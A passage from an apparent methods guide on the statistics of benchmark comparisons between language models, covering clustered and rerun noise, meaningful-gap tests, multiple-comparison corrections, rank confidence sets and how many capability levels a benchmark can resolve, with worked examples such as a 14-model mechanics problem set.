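Grouped items, such as several questions about one passage, can make a gap between two models less certain, just as they can a single score. An evaluator can correct for this by calculating the standard error from group totals or by resampling whole groups in the bootstrap. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* asks each question in several paraphrases, so it resamples whole questions.

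Grouping affects a comparison only if the *difference* between the models varies from group to group. If physics questions are equally hard for both, the shared difficulty cancels out. Kotawala measures the effect with a multiplier on the required number of items:

multiplier = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the average group size, and ICC, the intraclass correlation, measures how similar the values of D are within a group. Even a tiny correlation matters if the groups are large. MMLU-Pro has 14 subjects with an average of 859 questions each. The fourth and fifth models were 6.6 points apart, and N* was only 433 assuming independence. But the gap was concentrated in certain subjects, and the resulting ICC of 0.036 raised N* about 31-fold, to 13,621, more questions than the benchmark contains.

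With this correction, six of the nine neighbouring pairs fell short, up from four. The exact count is uncertain because there are only 14 subjects, but when Kotawala resampled them, he got five or six pairs in 99.9% of cases. The fourth and fifth models would still differ significantly on his corrected figures, with a gap of about 2.6 standard errors.

Whether to apply the correction depends on the claim, as does the choice between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. The correction is right if MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects represent the many subjects a user might ask about, but too severe if the user cares only about these 14, in these proportions.

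### Noise from reruns

The two sources of chance in a single score also affect a comparison: the selection of items (*item-sampling noise*) and the models' inconsistency between attempts (*rerun noise*). If each model makes R runs through N items, the variance of the paired difference is:

Var(gap) = ( V_items + V_reruns / R ) / N

V_items measures how much the true difference between the two models' success rates varies from item to item. V_reruns is the average run-to-run variance on one item, summed over the two models.

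Suppose V_items is 0.06, V_reruns is 0.18 and there are 400 items. With one run each, the standard error of the gap is 2.4 points. Four runs reduce it to 1.6, and no number of runs could bring it below 1.2. A single run on 1,600 items would also give 1.2, with the same number of attempts as four runs on 400. For a fixed number of attempts, new items always reduce the standard error more than reruns do, but someone has to write them, and a rerun takes only computing time.

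Reruns are more useful for comparing models than for measuring one model alone, because pairing the models' scores item by item cancels much of the item-sampling noise but none of the rerun noise. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With single, unpaired runs, a gap between models that score around 50% must be about 11 points to be significant. Either pairing or averaging over many runs reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

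To combine the two methods, the evaluator averages each model's runs on each item, then takes the difference between the models. The item scores are now fractions, so the paired bootstrap replaces McNemar's test. The evaluator should not lower the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, to remove rerun noise. In Miller's example, success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each becomes 0 or 1 at temperature zero. This removes the rerun noise but triples the variance between items, which reruns can't reduce.

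Some published "noise floors" include only rerun noise. Zhang and colleagues ran six models three times each on the 1,586 images of DecoyCount, under three versions of the questions. The standard deviation of a model's score between runs was typically 0.70 points. They multiplied this by 1.96 and √2 to get a minimum gap of 1.93 points between two single runs. The calculation leaves out item-sampling noise, because every run used the same images. It also makes no allowance for statistical power, so a true gap of 1.93 points would reach the threshold only half the time. For a model that scores 32%, Wang's rule gives a significance threshold of about 2.3 points and a minimum detectable gap of about 3.3. The 0.70 figure is also pooled across models, and on the standard questions Kimi K3's scores varied about twice as much as GPT-6 Astra's.

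Leaving out item-sampling noise matters more on small benchmarks. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, tested three models on 150 tool-calling tasks, in which a model must send a correctly structured request to software. They ran each model ten times at temperature zero, and at most four of the 150 tasks ever changed result. The difference between two runs of the same model had a standard deviation of 0.28 to 1.1 points. The audit held the tasks fixed, which excludes item-sampling noise by design, and by this measure alone a gap of a little over 2 points would look real. For a model that scores about 81% on 150 tasks, Wang's rule gives a standard error of 3.2 points for the difference, so a gap would need to be over 6 points to be significant.

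The audit also tried four harmless changes to the prompts, such as adding an instruction to use the tools provided. It reports that these caused 11 to 58 times as much variation as reruns did. That ratio is misleading because it compares variation on individual tasks with variation in whole scores. Dividing the task-level figures by √150 puts them on roughly the same scale, and the ratio falls to between about 1 and 5. No model's average score differed by more than about 2 points between prompts.

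Rerun noise can be larger than this, even at temperature zero. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran each test 30 times with various models and reasoning strategies, some of which call a model many times for one answer. Scores varied about as much at temperature zero as at 0.7. On one set of questions that require several facts, the leading strategy beat its nearest rival in only 77% of runs, and the leading model beat its rival in 88%. An average over 30 runs can still establish that the leaders are better, but ranking systems by one run each risks getting the order wrong. An evaluator should measure rerun noise in a pilot on the actual benchmark, especially if its tasks involve many steps.

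### How large a gap matters?

With enough items, almost any two models will differ significantly. The top two models in Kotawala's MMLU-Pro data were 1.18 points apart (95% interval about 0.9 to 1.5), with a p-value below one in a trillion. The difference is real, but few people would call it a difference in capability level. To rule out such cases, the evaluator needs to choose a *smallest meaningful gap*, below which two models count as equally able, before seeing the results.

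The best way to set the smallest gap that matters is to start from a decision that depends on the score. For example, a company might handle 1,000 support requests a month, with each failure costing $10 of staff time. If the stronger model costs an extra $400 a month, it saves money only if it prevents more than 40 failures a month. If the benchmark's items resemble the company's requests, the gap must therefore exceed 4 percentage points to matter for this decision.

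A benchmark for general use isn't tied to a single decision. Its developer can instead judge a gap against the gap between two models that users already treat as different, or against how far scores move under changes that shouldn't affect them. If rewording the prompts moves a score by 2 points, as in the tool-calling audit, a 1-point lead is weak evidence of a difference in ability. The 6.7-point shift in DecoyCount is a less certain guide, because the wording "are visible" may change which objects a person would count.

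The same gap can also mean different things at different points on the scale. Going from 50% to 52% removes one failure in 25, while going from 97% to 99% removes two in three. Near the ceiling, it may make more sense to set the smallest meaningful gap as a proportion of failures.

Published conventions differ by a factor of ten, mainly because they measure different things. Benchmark² (Qian and colleagues) uses a threshold of 0.02, or 2 points, for the difference between two models' scores. *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026) uses about 0.20 for the difference between the best and worst of eight models on a single recommended practice. Its benchmarks test professional advice in teaching, dietetics and caregiving.

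The range from the best to the worst model in a panel is naturally larger than the gap between two models. If ability followed a bell curve, the expected range across eight models would be about two and a half times the expected gap between two chosen at random. Scores on a single teaching practice are also noisier because they rest on fewer items, and one very weak model can be enough to produce a wide range. On the teaching questions, Mixtral-8x7B averaged 21%, about what guessing would achieve, and Llama-3.3-70B averaged 36%. The other six models averaged between 67% and 73%. The best and worst models were more than 0.20 apart on nearly every teaching practice, but this is little evidence that the benchmark can separate those six.

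Neither number is well supported as a general standard. Chen, Le and colleagues justify their thresholds partly by analogy with student grades. They give 0.5 as an example of strong separation because a student with 100 marks clearly differs from one with 50, but they warn that values for models aren't directly comparable with those for students. A 2-point threshold is better suited to counting levels because it applies to pairs of models, but it is well below the minimum detectable gap of about 7 points on a 400-item benchmark.

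To show that a gap is meaningful, the evaluator tests whether it exceeds the smallest meaningful gap, not just zero. The simplest method is to check that the lower end of the 95% interval for the paired difference is above that minimum. In the 50-item example, the interval runs from about 3 to 29 points. If the smallest meaningful gap is 5 points, model A is probably better than B, but the data don't show that it is better by enough to matter. With the same proportions on 400 items, the interval would run from about 11 to 21 points, entirely above the 5-point minimum.

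If the whole interval lies between zero and the minimum, as it would for the top two MMLU-Pro models with a 2-point minimum, the difference is real but too small to count. If the interval includes both zero and the minimum, the data can't settle whether there is a difference or whether it is large enough to count. Failing to find a difference doesn't show that two models are equal. Showing that requires a separate equivalence test.

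This stricter test needs more items, because the formula now uses the true gap minus the minimum meaningful gap, instead of the full true gap. For a true gap of 16 points and the same SD(D) as in the example, detecting any difference takes 66 items, and showing that it exceeds 5 points takes about 140. If the true gap is only slightly above the minimum, the required number of items becomes impractically large. A benchmark meant to separate several levels therefore needs models whose true scores differ by well over the minimum.

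## How do comparisons of pairs add up to a count of levels?

A pair of models is *resolved* if the evaluator's chosen test finds that one is better than the other. A panel of 14 models has 91 pairs, and the evaluator needs to turn the 91 results into one number of levels. Treating unresolved pairs as ties and sorting the models into tied groups often fails, because A and B can be unresolved, and B and C unresolved, while A and C are resolved.

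### Why unresolved pairs don't form groups

In *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) ran 14 models on 25 hard mechanics problems. Claude Opus 5 solved all 25, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 22 and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19. Opus 5 therefore solved 3 problems that GPT-5.6 Sol missed (p = 0.25 in McNemar's test) and 6 that Opus 4.8 missed (p = 0.03). GPT-5.6 Sol solved three more problems than Opus 4.8, and a lead of three can't give a p-value below 0.25 in this test.

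At the 5% significance level, the test separates Opus 5 from Opus 4.8 but separates neither from GPT-5.6 Sol. If "unresolved" meant "at the same level", Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 would both be at GPT-5.6 Sol's level, and so at the same level as each other, even though the test separates them. An evaluator could group GPT-5.6 Sol with either model, and the data give no reason to prefer one grouping.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, resample a benchmark's tasks to estimate the range of ranks each model could plausibly hold. To form tiers, they go down the leaderboard, adding models to a tier as long as all the ranges in it share at least one rank. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, 13 of 173 models fall in the leading tier. Wider ranges reduce the number of tiers from 15 to 8 on SWE-bench Verified, and from 2 to 1 on the airline section of Tau2-Bench, a customer service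 test.

Xu and colleagues say that models in the same tier have an unresolved ranking and aren't necessarily equal. By default, their ranges cover 80% of the resampled ranks for each model separately, so the number of tiers is not guaranteed at 95% confidence.

### The longest chain

A *chain* is a sequence of models in which the test resolves each one as better than the next. A benchmark shows as many levels as there are models in its longest chain. In the example above, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 form a chain of two, and no chain includes all three models, so the benchmark shows two levels. This count doesn't require assigning GPT-5.6 Sol to either level.

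*Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) gives a simple way to find the longest chain. A model goes in tier 1 if no other model is resolved as better than it. Every other model goes one tier below the lowest-placed model resolved as better than it. The number of tiers equals the length of the longest chain.

A model in tier 3 has at least two models above it, but the tiers aren't groups of equals. GPT-5.6 Sol would be in tier 1 and Opus 4.8 in tier 2, even though the test doesn't separate them.

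The length of the longest chain is useful because it comes with a guarantee. Let θ be a model's true ability, meaning its average score over the whole pool of items, and let K be the number of different values of θ in the panel. Let L be the length of the longest chain. Suppose the evaluator's procedure has at least a 95% probability of getting every resolved pair right. The proof then has three steps:

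1. If every resolved pair is right, each model in the longest chain has a higher true ability than the next, so θ₁ > θ₂ > … > θ_L.
2. These are L different values, so K is at least L.
3. Step 1 applies with at least 95% probability, so L ≤ K with at least 95% probability.

L is a 95% lower bound on the number of distinct true abilities. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) applies the same reasoning to ranks. If all the pairwise confidence intervals contain the true differences, every ordering based on them is correct. The evaluator can search the results for the longest chain without weakening the guarantee, which already covers every resolved pair.

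The length of the longest chain is only a lower bound on the number of ability levels in the panel. If the longest chain has two models, the panel may still have a third level that the benchmark has too few items to detect.

Two different models almost never have exactly the same true ability, so K is usually the number of models in the panel. A longer benchmark will therefore tend to show more levels, and some of them may be only a fraction of a point apart. To prevent this, the evaluator can count only pairs that pass the stricter test against the smallest meaningful gap. If that gap is 5 points, a chain of three means that the top model is at least 10 points better than the bottom one. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) uses a similar margin of 2 accuracy points in its rankings.

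### Three models named in advance

The guarantee holds only if all the resolved pairs are correct at the same time. How hard this is to achieve depends on when the evaluator chooses the chain.

Suppose the evaluator writes down a predicted ranking of three models before running anything, for example Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 nano, from best to worst, from the panel suggested earlier. The evaluator tests the gap between each adjacent pair at the 5% level and claims three levels only if both tests pass.

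This is an *intersection-union test*, and it needs no correction for making two comparisons. If the claim is false, at least one of the two gaps doesn't exist. The test for that gap has at most a 5% chance of passing by mistake, so the chance that both tests pass is also at most 5%.

The method extends to longer chains, but every gap has to be significant. If an evaluator names five models and only some of the gaps are significant, they can't switch to the best three of the five, because they would then be choosing the chain based on the results.

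### A chain picked from the results

More often, an evaluator runs a whole panel and looks for a chain afterward. If all 14 models in a panel were equally able, 91 pairwise tests at the 5% level could produce four or five false differences on average, and some of these could form a false chain. Choosing models after seeing their scores also favours lucky ones. Xu and colleagues estimate that the scores of the two tied leaders on SWE-bench Verified are 0.9 points too high for this reason, while the typical new record in 2025 beat the previous one by 0.8 points.

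The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% error rate by the number of pairs. With 91 pairs, a difference counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.05/91, or about 0.00055. The chance of at least one error is no more than the sum of the chances of error for each pair, so it stays within 5% however the models' results are related.

Whether a result is significant can depend on how many comparisons the correction covers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 beat Claude Sonnet 5 by 11 to 0 on the mechanics problems, which gives p = 0.00098. Yang and Wang treated this as one of six planned comparisons, and it remained significant after correction (p = 0.006), but it is not significant after correction for 91 pairs.

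*Holm's method* is slightly less strict. The evaluator sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/91, the next with 0.05/90 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. *Tukey's honest significant difference test* instead uses the distribution of the largest difference that noise would produce between any two models. For 14 models with independent and equally precise scores, it requires a gap of about 3.35 standard errors, while Bonferroni requires 3.46.

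A method also has to limit the chance of resolving a pair in the wrong direction, since a chain depends on the order of its models. Al Mohamad, Goeman and van Zwet (2018), in *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions*, prove that Tukey's test does this. An existing step-by-step version of the test finds more differences, but nobody had proved that it controls errors of direction, so they rejected it and developed their own.

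Small panels allow a more efficient approach. Three models have 13 possible true orderings if ties are allowed, as *Simultaneous confidence sets for ranks using the partitioning principle* (Al Mohamad, van Zwet and colleagues, 2018) sets out. One ordering has all three equal, six have two levels and six have three levels. Only one of the 13 can be true, so the evaluator can test each at the full 5% significance level and still have at most a 5% chance of rejecting the true one. If the tests reject all seven orderings with fewer than three levels, the evaluator can conclude that the panel has three.

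However, the number of orderings grows very quickly with the number of models. Khosravi and Huo report 545,835 orderings for eight models, and they use shortcuts for larger panels.

Their method also lets an evaluator check the results after every item. For each ordered pair of models, an imaginary gambler bets on each item that the first model will outscore the second. If the first model isn't better, the gambler's money can't grow on average, so a large gain is evidence that the first model is better. In a simulation with six equally able models and 200 checks, ordinary methods with a nominal 5% error rate made at least one false claim in 30% to 51% of runs.

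This flexibility reduces power on a very small benchmark. With 14 models, the default bets and a Bonferroni correction, detecting a gap between two models takes 25 disagreements that all favour the same model, compared with 12 for the exact McNemar test. The loss is much smaller when an evaluator runs a fixed benchmark in random order. Khosravi and Huo found little loss of power in that setting at a single check halfway through or later.

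### Confidence sets for ranks

Resolved pairs can also show how uncertain each model's rank is. If the test resolves six models as better than model X, then X can't rank higher than seventh. If it resolves 13 as worse, X can't be among the bottom 13. For a panel of M models, the possible ranks run from

1 + (number resolved as better) to M − (number resolved as worse).

This range is a *confidence set* for the model's rank. The sets are *simultaneous* if, with at least 95% probability, every set contains its model's true rank. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) builds such sets for language models at a given prompt. The sets widen when the data leave more pairs unresolved.

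*csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to the 2018 PISA maths test, which compares 15-year-olds in 37 countries. Germany's set of plausible ranks runs from 7th to 24th. Colombia's contains only 37th, while Mexico's and Chile's contain two ranks each. Japan, Korea, Estonia, the Netherlands and Poland had the five highest scores, but by a separate calculation, 12 countries could be in the true top five.

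Rank sets make it easy to check for three levels. If a model's set excludes both first and last place, at least one model is resolved as better than it and at least one as worse, so it is the middle of a chain of three. In the PISA results, Germany meets this condition, with six countries above it and 13 below. Although Germany's exact rank is very uncertain, the results show at least four levels, because Germany is also resolved as better than Mexico, and Mexico as better than Colombia.

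To make the sets simultaneous, Chetverikov and colleagues simulate the noise in all the scores many times, each time recording the largest standardised difference between any two countries. An observed standardised difference counts only if it exceeds 95% of these maximums. This method works like Tukey's test but can also account for correlated scores, which arise when models attempt the same items.

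The set for a single country needs a smaller correction, because it involves only that country's 36 comparisons with the others. The United Kingdom came 13th, and its set runs from 7th to 23rd. An evaluator who names only the middle model in advance can use the same method, which in a panel of 14 reduces the number of comparisons to correct for from 91 to 13. This smaller correction isn't enough if the evaluator picks the chain's middle model from the results. Al Mohamad and colleagues make a similar criticism of earlier hospital rankings, which presented the whole list but corrected separately for each hospital.

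They also warn against the popular shortcut of resampling the data, ranking everyone again and using the middle 95% of each one's ranks. Resampling adds more noise to scores that are already noisy, so models that are truly equal can look ordered. In a simulation with ten nearly equal institutions, sets meant to contain all the true ranks 95% of the time did so only 37% of the time. Xu and colleagues reduce this problem by resampling fewer tasks than the benchmark contains. They prove that their tiers are correct for very large benchmarks if the models fall into exactly tied groups, an assumption they describe as an idealisation.

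### The fewest items that can show three levels

A very small benchmark can't show three levels, however different the models are, because the exact McNemar test can't separate two models that disagree on only a few items. If two models disagree on k items and every disagreement favours the same one, the p-value is 2/2ᵏ. Five such disagreements give 0.063, which is too high for a 5% test, and six give 0.031.

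A chain of three needs six items that the top model solves and the middle one doesn't, plus six that the middle model solves and the bottom one doesn't. These must be different items, because the middle model fails the first six and solves the second six. Three named models therefore need at least 12 items, and the scores would have to be exactly 12, 6 and 0. (A one-sided test, which is legitimate when the evaluator has named the order in advance, would reduce this to ten.)

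The minimum is higher for a chain picked from the results:

| Chain | Pairs to correct for | Disagreements per gap | Minimum items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models named in advance | None | 6 | 12 |
| Picked from 7 models | 21 | 10 | 20 |
| Picked from 14 models | 91 | 12 | 24 |

With 14 models, 11 disagreements give a p-value of 0.00098 and 12 give 0.00049, and only the second is below the corrected threshold of 0.00055. These figures assume one run per model and a Bonferroni correction. Prime Intellect's default of five examples is below every minimum in the table, so that many examples with one attempt at each can't show three levels for any panel.

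Real models rarely produce such perfect results, so a useful benchmark needs many more items than the minimum. Suppose the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting both gaps in a chain of three. If the test for each gap has 90% power, each has a 10% chance of missing a real difference, and the chance of missing at least one is no more than 20%. The formula for N* then applies to each gap with 1.28 as the z value for power, where 80% power used 0.84:

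N = ( (1.96 + 1.28) × SD(D) / gap )²

If the true accuracies are 20%, 50% and 80% and the models' errors are independent, the variance of D is 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41 for both gaps. The required number of items is 10.5 × 0.41/0.09, or about 48. For a chain picked from 14 models, 3.46 replaces 1.96, which slightly more than doubles the number:

| True accuracies | Correlation between models | Named in advance | Picked from 14 models |
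|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 50%, 80% | 0 | 48 | 103 |
| 40%, 50%, 60% | 0 | 515 | 1,100 |
| 40%, 50%, 60% | 0.5 | 258 | 550 |

The formula gives values that are slightly too low for small benchmarks. With the exact McNemar test, the 48 in the first row rises to between 55 and 60.

The position of the middle model matters as much as the range. If the accuracies were 20%, 70% and 80%, the top and bottom models would be as far apart as in the first row, but separating the top two would require about 390 items instead of 48. The evaluator should therefore look for a middle model likely to score about halfway between the others. Having several candidates in the middle level makes finding one more likely.

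### A worked example: 14 models on mechanics problems

Yang and Wang wrote two sets of mechanics problems that separate nearly the same panel into different numbers of levels. One set, Tier 1, has 52 standard problems, each on a single topic. Of the 13 models that attempted it, 11 solved between 45 and 52 problems. The other two, Claude Haiku 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b, solved 13 and 11.

Tier 1 shows two levels. All 11 strong models are far ahead of the two weak ones, but a third level would require a resolved pair within one of these groups. The largest possible gap among the strong models is 7 to 0, between a model with a perfect score and the one that solved 45, which gives p = 0.016. With 13 models there are 78 pairs, so the threshold is 0.00064 and this pair is unresolved. An evaluator who had chosen in advance to compare only these two models and Haiku 4.5 could have claimed three levels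 from the same results.

Because most models did so well, Yang and Wang then created Tier 2, the set of 25 harder problems. Each combines two kinds of behaviour that textbooks usually treat separately, such as a steel beam that springs back under a small load but bends permanently under a large one. The scores were much more spread out:

| Solved (of 25) | Models |
|---|---|
| 25 | Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra |
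| 24 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| 23 | Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol |
| 22 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 19 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| 17 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| 16 | GPT-5.5 |
| 15 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| 13 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
| 0 | Claude Haiku 4.5, gpt-oss-120b |

Tier 2 shows three levels. GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 problems and Sonnet 5 solved 13, so Astra wins that comparison by 12 to 0 (p = 0.00049). Haiku 4.5 solved none, so Sonnet 5 beats it by 13 to 0 (p = 0.00024). Both p-values are below 0.00055, the threshold for the 91 pairs among 14 models. A three-level chain needs at least 24 problems to meet that threshold, one fewer than Tier 2 has. If Sonnet 5 had solved one more problem, its comparison with Astra would have been 11 to 0, and the benchmark would have shown only two levels.

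The test finds a significant difference in 26 of the 91 pairs, and 24 of these include one of the two models that solved nothing. Among the seven models that solved 22 or more, the largest possible result is 3 to 0, which wouldn't be significant even without a correction. Tier 2 therefore doesn't help someone choose among those seven.

This count stays the same if any one model except Sonnet 5 is removed. Without GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5 can take its place at the top of the chain, and without Haiku 4.5, gpt-oss-120b can take its place at the bottom. Removing any other model besides Sonnet 5 leaves the chain unchanged. With 13 models, the threshold rises to 0.00064, but a gap still needs 12 disagreements.

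Every chain of three in the data includes Sonnet 5, so removing it reduces the count of levels to two. The next model up, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 15 problems and lost to the leaders by only 10 to 0.

Yang and Wang also used Sonnet 5 to screen the problems. They generally kept a family of problems only if Sonnet 5 failed at least two of three trial versions, and they dropped one family because Sonnet 5 could solve it. The problems in the final set were new, but this choice of families probably made Sonnet 5 look weaker relative to the leaders. Excluding Sonnet 5 from the panel for that reason leaves two levels.

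Sonnet 5's score of 13 is also uncertain because it comes from a single run, while GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 problems in each of three runs. The score depends on the grading tolerance too. When Yang and Wang loosened it by up to five times, Sonnet 5 gained up to four correct answers, which would reduce Astra's lead to 8 to 0.

The 25 problems come from five families of five. Sonnet 5 solved nine of the ten problems about two-span beams and turbine disks but only four of the 15 in the other three families, so its middle position comes mostly from doing well on two kinds of problem and poorly on three. If the claim is about mechanics in general, the family is a more appropriate unit than the problem. Astra beat Sonnet 5 in four families and tied in one, and this 4 to 0 result gives p = 0.125. Even 5 to 0 would give 0.063, so no comparison of this kind can reach the 5% level with only five families.

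Two levels is therefore the safer count for Tier 2, although the scores suggest that a larger version would show three. If each model solved the same share of 50 problems, Opus 4.8 would lose to the leaders by 12 to 0 and beat Haiku 4.5 by 38 to 0, which would make it the middle of a chain of three. Each of the four models that scored between 15 and 19 or just below, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, would also complete a chain, so the count would no longer depend on Sonnet 5. New problem families would be more valuable than extra problems from the existing five, because they would also support a broader claim.

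### Why clustering algorithms don't answer the question

Many clustering algorithms can indicate how many groups to use, so they seem like a direct way to count capability levels. The three algorithms used in *One Capability or Many?* grouped its 409 models into two clusters.

The study chose the number of clusters mainly by trying different numbers and picking the one with the highest average *silhouette score*. A model's silhouette score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, where a is its average distance to the other models in its cluster and b is its average distance to the models in the nearest other cluster.

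Suppose six models score 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% on a benchmark so long that each score has a standard error of half a point. Every pair is resolved, so the longest chain has six models. Dividing the models into two clusters of three gives an average silhouette of 0.51, and three clusters of two give 0.42. Using more clusters lowers the average further, so choosing the highest silhouette gives two clusters. The benchmark clearly distinguishes six levels, even though the scores are evenly spaced.

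Choosing the number of clusters by silhouette can also overcount levels, because the silhouette is defined only for two or more clusters. If six equally able models got slightly different scores by chance, this method would still divide them into at least two groups.

Both errors arise because the algorithm uses only the scores, not their standard errors. Six models with the scores above would form the same two clusters on a benchmark of 20 items as on one of 10,000. The longest chain would grow with the number of items, because smaller standard errors make more pairs distinguishable.

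Clusters also depend heavily on which models are in the panel. Adding several models that score around 35% could fill the space between two clusters or create a third, even though the benchmark measures the original models as well as before.

A second method in *One Capability or Many?*, the *gap statistic*, compares the clusters with those an algorithm would find in data with no real groups. Unlike the silhouette, it can select a single cluster. For the 409 models, the statistic kept rising with the number of clusters and never peaked, so the paper reports the result as inconclusive. The two clusters had silhouettes of 0.47 to 0.50, slightly below the 0.51 for the six evenly spaced models.

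## Can one index say how many levels a benchmark resolves?

Finding the longest chain requires a test result for every pair of models. Benchmark papers more often report a single index of how well the benchmark separates models. Most of these indices measure how spread out the scores are, and only those from psychometrics are meant to count levels.

### The separation index and strata

Scores in a group vary partly because the people or models differ in ability and partly because each score contains some error. If the errors don't depend on ability, the two variances add up:

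observed variance = true variance + error variance

An evaluator can calculate the observed variance from the scores, and estimate the error variance by averaging the squared standard errors. Subtracting one from the other leaves an estimate of the true variance. The *separation index*, G, compares the two on the scale of the scores:

G = true standard deviation / typical standard error

*Reliability* expresses the same information as a number from 0 to 1, the share of the observed variance that reflects real differences:

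reliability = true variance / observed variance = G² / (1 + G²)

Suppose the observed variance is 125 squared points and the typical standard error is 5 points. The error variance is 25, so the true variance is 100 and the true standard deviation is 10. G is 10/5 = 2, and reliability is 100/125 = 0.8.

Wright and Masters (2002), in *Number of Person or Item Strata*, explain how to turn G into a number of levels, which they call *strata*, using a formula from their 1982 book. The reasoning has three steps:

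1. A significant difference between two independent scores takes 2.77 standard errors. Wright and Masters round this up to 3 and use it as the distance between levels.
2. If true ability follows a bell curve, about 95% of the group lies within two standard deviations of the mean. That range is four true standard deviations wide, or 4G standard errors.
3. The centres of the top and bottom levels sit one standard error inside the ends of this range, so they are 4G − 2 standard errors apart. With H levels, that distance contains H − 1 steps of 3, so 3(H − 1) = 4G − 2.

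Solving for H gives:

H = (4G + 1) / 3

Three levels therefore require G = 2, which corresponds to a reliability of 0.8. The range is then eight standard errors wide, and the levels are centred at the mean and at three standard errors above and below it.

However, Wright (1996), in *Reliability and Separation*, uses G itself as the number of levels, so G = 2 means only two levels, and three levels require G = 3, or a reliability of 0.9. Both conventions put the levels three standard errors apart, but they differ in how much of the bell curve the levels cover. G levels cover three standard deviations, or about 87% of the group, while H levels cover slightly more than four. Wright and Masters recommend H if the extreme scores represent real extremes of performance, and G if they could be accidental.

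The choice of convention can nearly double the count. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) reports a reliability of 0.872 and a G of 2.6 for language models' answers to a survey about computer skills. That is two full levels by one convention and almost four by the other. The guideline in the Winsteps manual allows for both by giving ranges, with a reliability of 0.8 meaning "2 or 3 levels" and 0.9 meaning "3 or 4 levels".

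### What happens when the panel isn't a bell curve

Both conventions infer the number of levels from the width of a bell curve, without checking whether any model is at each level. This is a reasonable shortcut for a thousand schoolchildren, but an evaluator's panel usually has between six and a few dozen models, and the evaluator picked them.

For example, applying the usual standard error formula to the published scores on Yang and Wang's harder mechanics problems gives a G of about 4.9 and an H of about 6.8. The two models that solved nothing account for most of both values. Without them, G falls to 2.1 and H to 3.1, and the longest chain shortens from three models to two. The formula also assigns a standard error of zero to every model that solved all the problems or none, which makes G somewhat too high.

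An unusual panel can also make the index too low. *Separation, Reliability and Skewed Distributions* (Wright, 2001) discusses a test with scores from 0 to 14 that had a reliability of only 0.62 in a sample bunched around the middle, which corresponds to a G of 1.3 and an H of 2. Wright then counted the levels without using the sample. Starting from the lowest score, he moved up to the first score at least two joint standard errors higher, where the joint standard error is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. That score began a new level, and he repeated the process from there. The test had room for four levels, starting at scores of 0, 5, 8 and 11.

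Wright's method gives the number of levels a test could distinguish if people were spread along the whole scale. A benchmark developer can use it to tell apart two problems that G doesn't distinguish. If the test could distinguish only two levels, the benchmark needs more items or more precise ones. If it could distinguish ten but the panel shows two, the models are bunched in one or two places on the scale.

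### Indices that measure spread

The simplest index for AI benchmarks is the *mean absolute deviation*, the average distance between a model's accuracy and the panel's average accuracy. Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024) call this "separability" in *AutoBencher*. Their system uses a language model to write test questions and looks for topics that score well on a combination of separability, difficulty and novelty. They want accuracies far apart because two models with similar accuracies can swap ranks when the questions change slightly.

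The index doesn't account for the number of questions. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare the paper's own 970 machine learning questions with 21 from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Across 12 models, the mean absolute deviation was 0.108 on the 970 questions and 0.056 on the 21. The small set may not separate the models at all, even though its deviation is about half as large. The best model got only 5 of the 21 questions right, and if all 12 models had a true accuracy of 15% and made independent errors, chance alone would produce a mean absolute deviation of about 0.06. On 970 questions, chance would produce no more than about 0.013, so most of the 0.108 must reflect real differences between the models.

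Qian and colleagues combine spread with a count of pairs in the *discriminability score* of Benchmark²:

discriminability = (standard deviation / mean) × √(share of pairs more than 0.02 apart)

They consider a score above 0.4 good and say that a benchmark below 0.2 barely discriminates between models. They say the share of pairs measures statistical significance, but the fixed 2-point threshold doesn't test for significance. AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, has only 30 problems, so each problem is worth more than 3 points and any two models with different scores count as a separated pair. AIME's score of 0.74 was the third highest of the 15 benchmarks.

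Dividing by the mean also favours hard benchmarks. Suppose three models score 10%, 20% and 30% on one benchmark, and 70%, 80% and 90% on another of the same length. The gaps are identical, and so are the standard errors, because p(1 − p) is the same for 10% and 90%. The benchmarks therefore separate the models equally well, if the models' errors are independent. But the discriminability score is 0.41 for the first benchmark and 0.10 for the second, so the first counts as good and the second as minimal. This bias may explain the low score of 0.16 for MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems on which 11 models scored between 49% and 87%. The top and bottom models are about 14 standard errors apart, which is far enough for a third level between them.

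*Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws on the scores that developers published for 117 models on 158 benchmarks. The index gives roughly equal weight to three qualities: how well a benchmark discriminates between models, how far it is from saturation, and how many capable models have a reported score on it. A high overall value is therefore weak evidence of how many levels a benchmark resolves. For example, Humanity's Last Exam ranks first overall with a discrimination score of 0.66, while the telecom section of Tau2-Bench ranks 20th with a discrimination score of 0.90.

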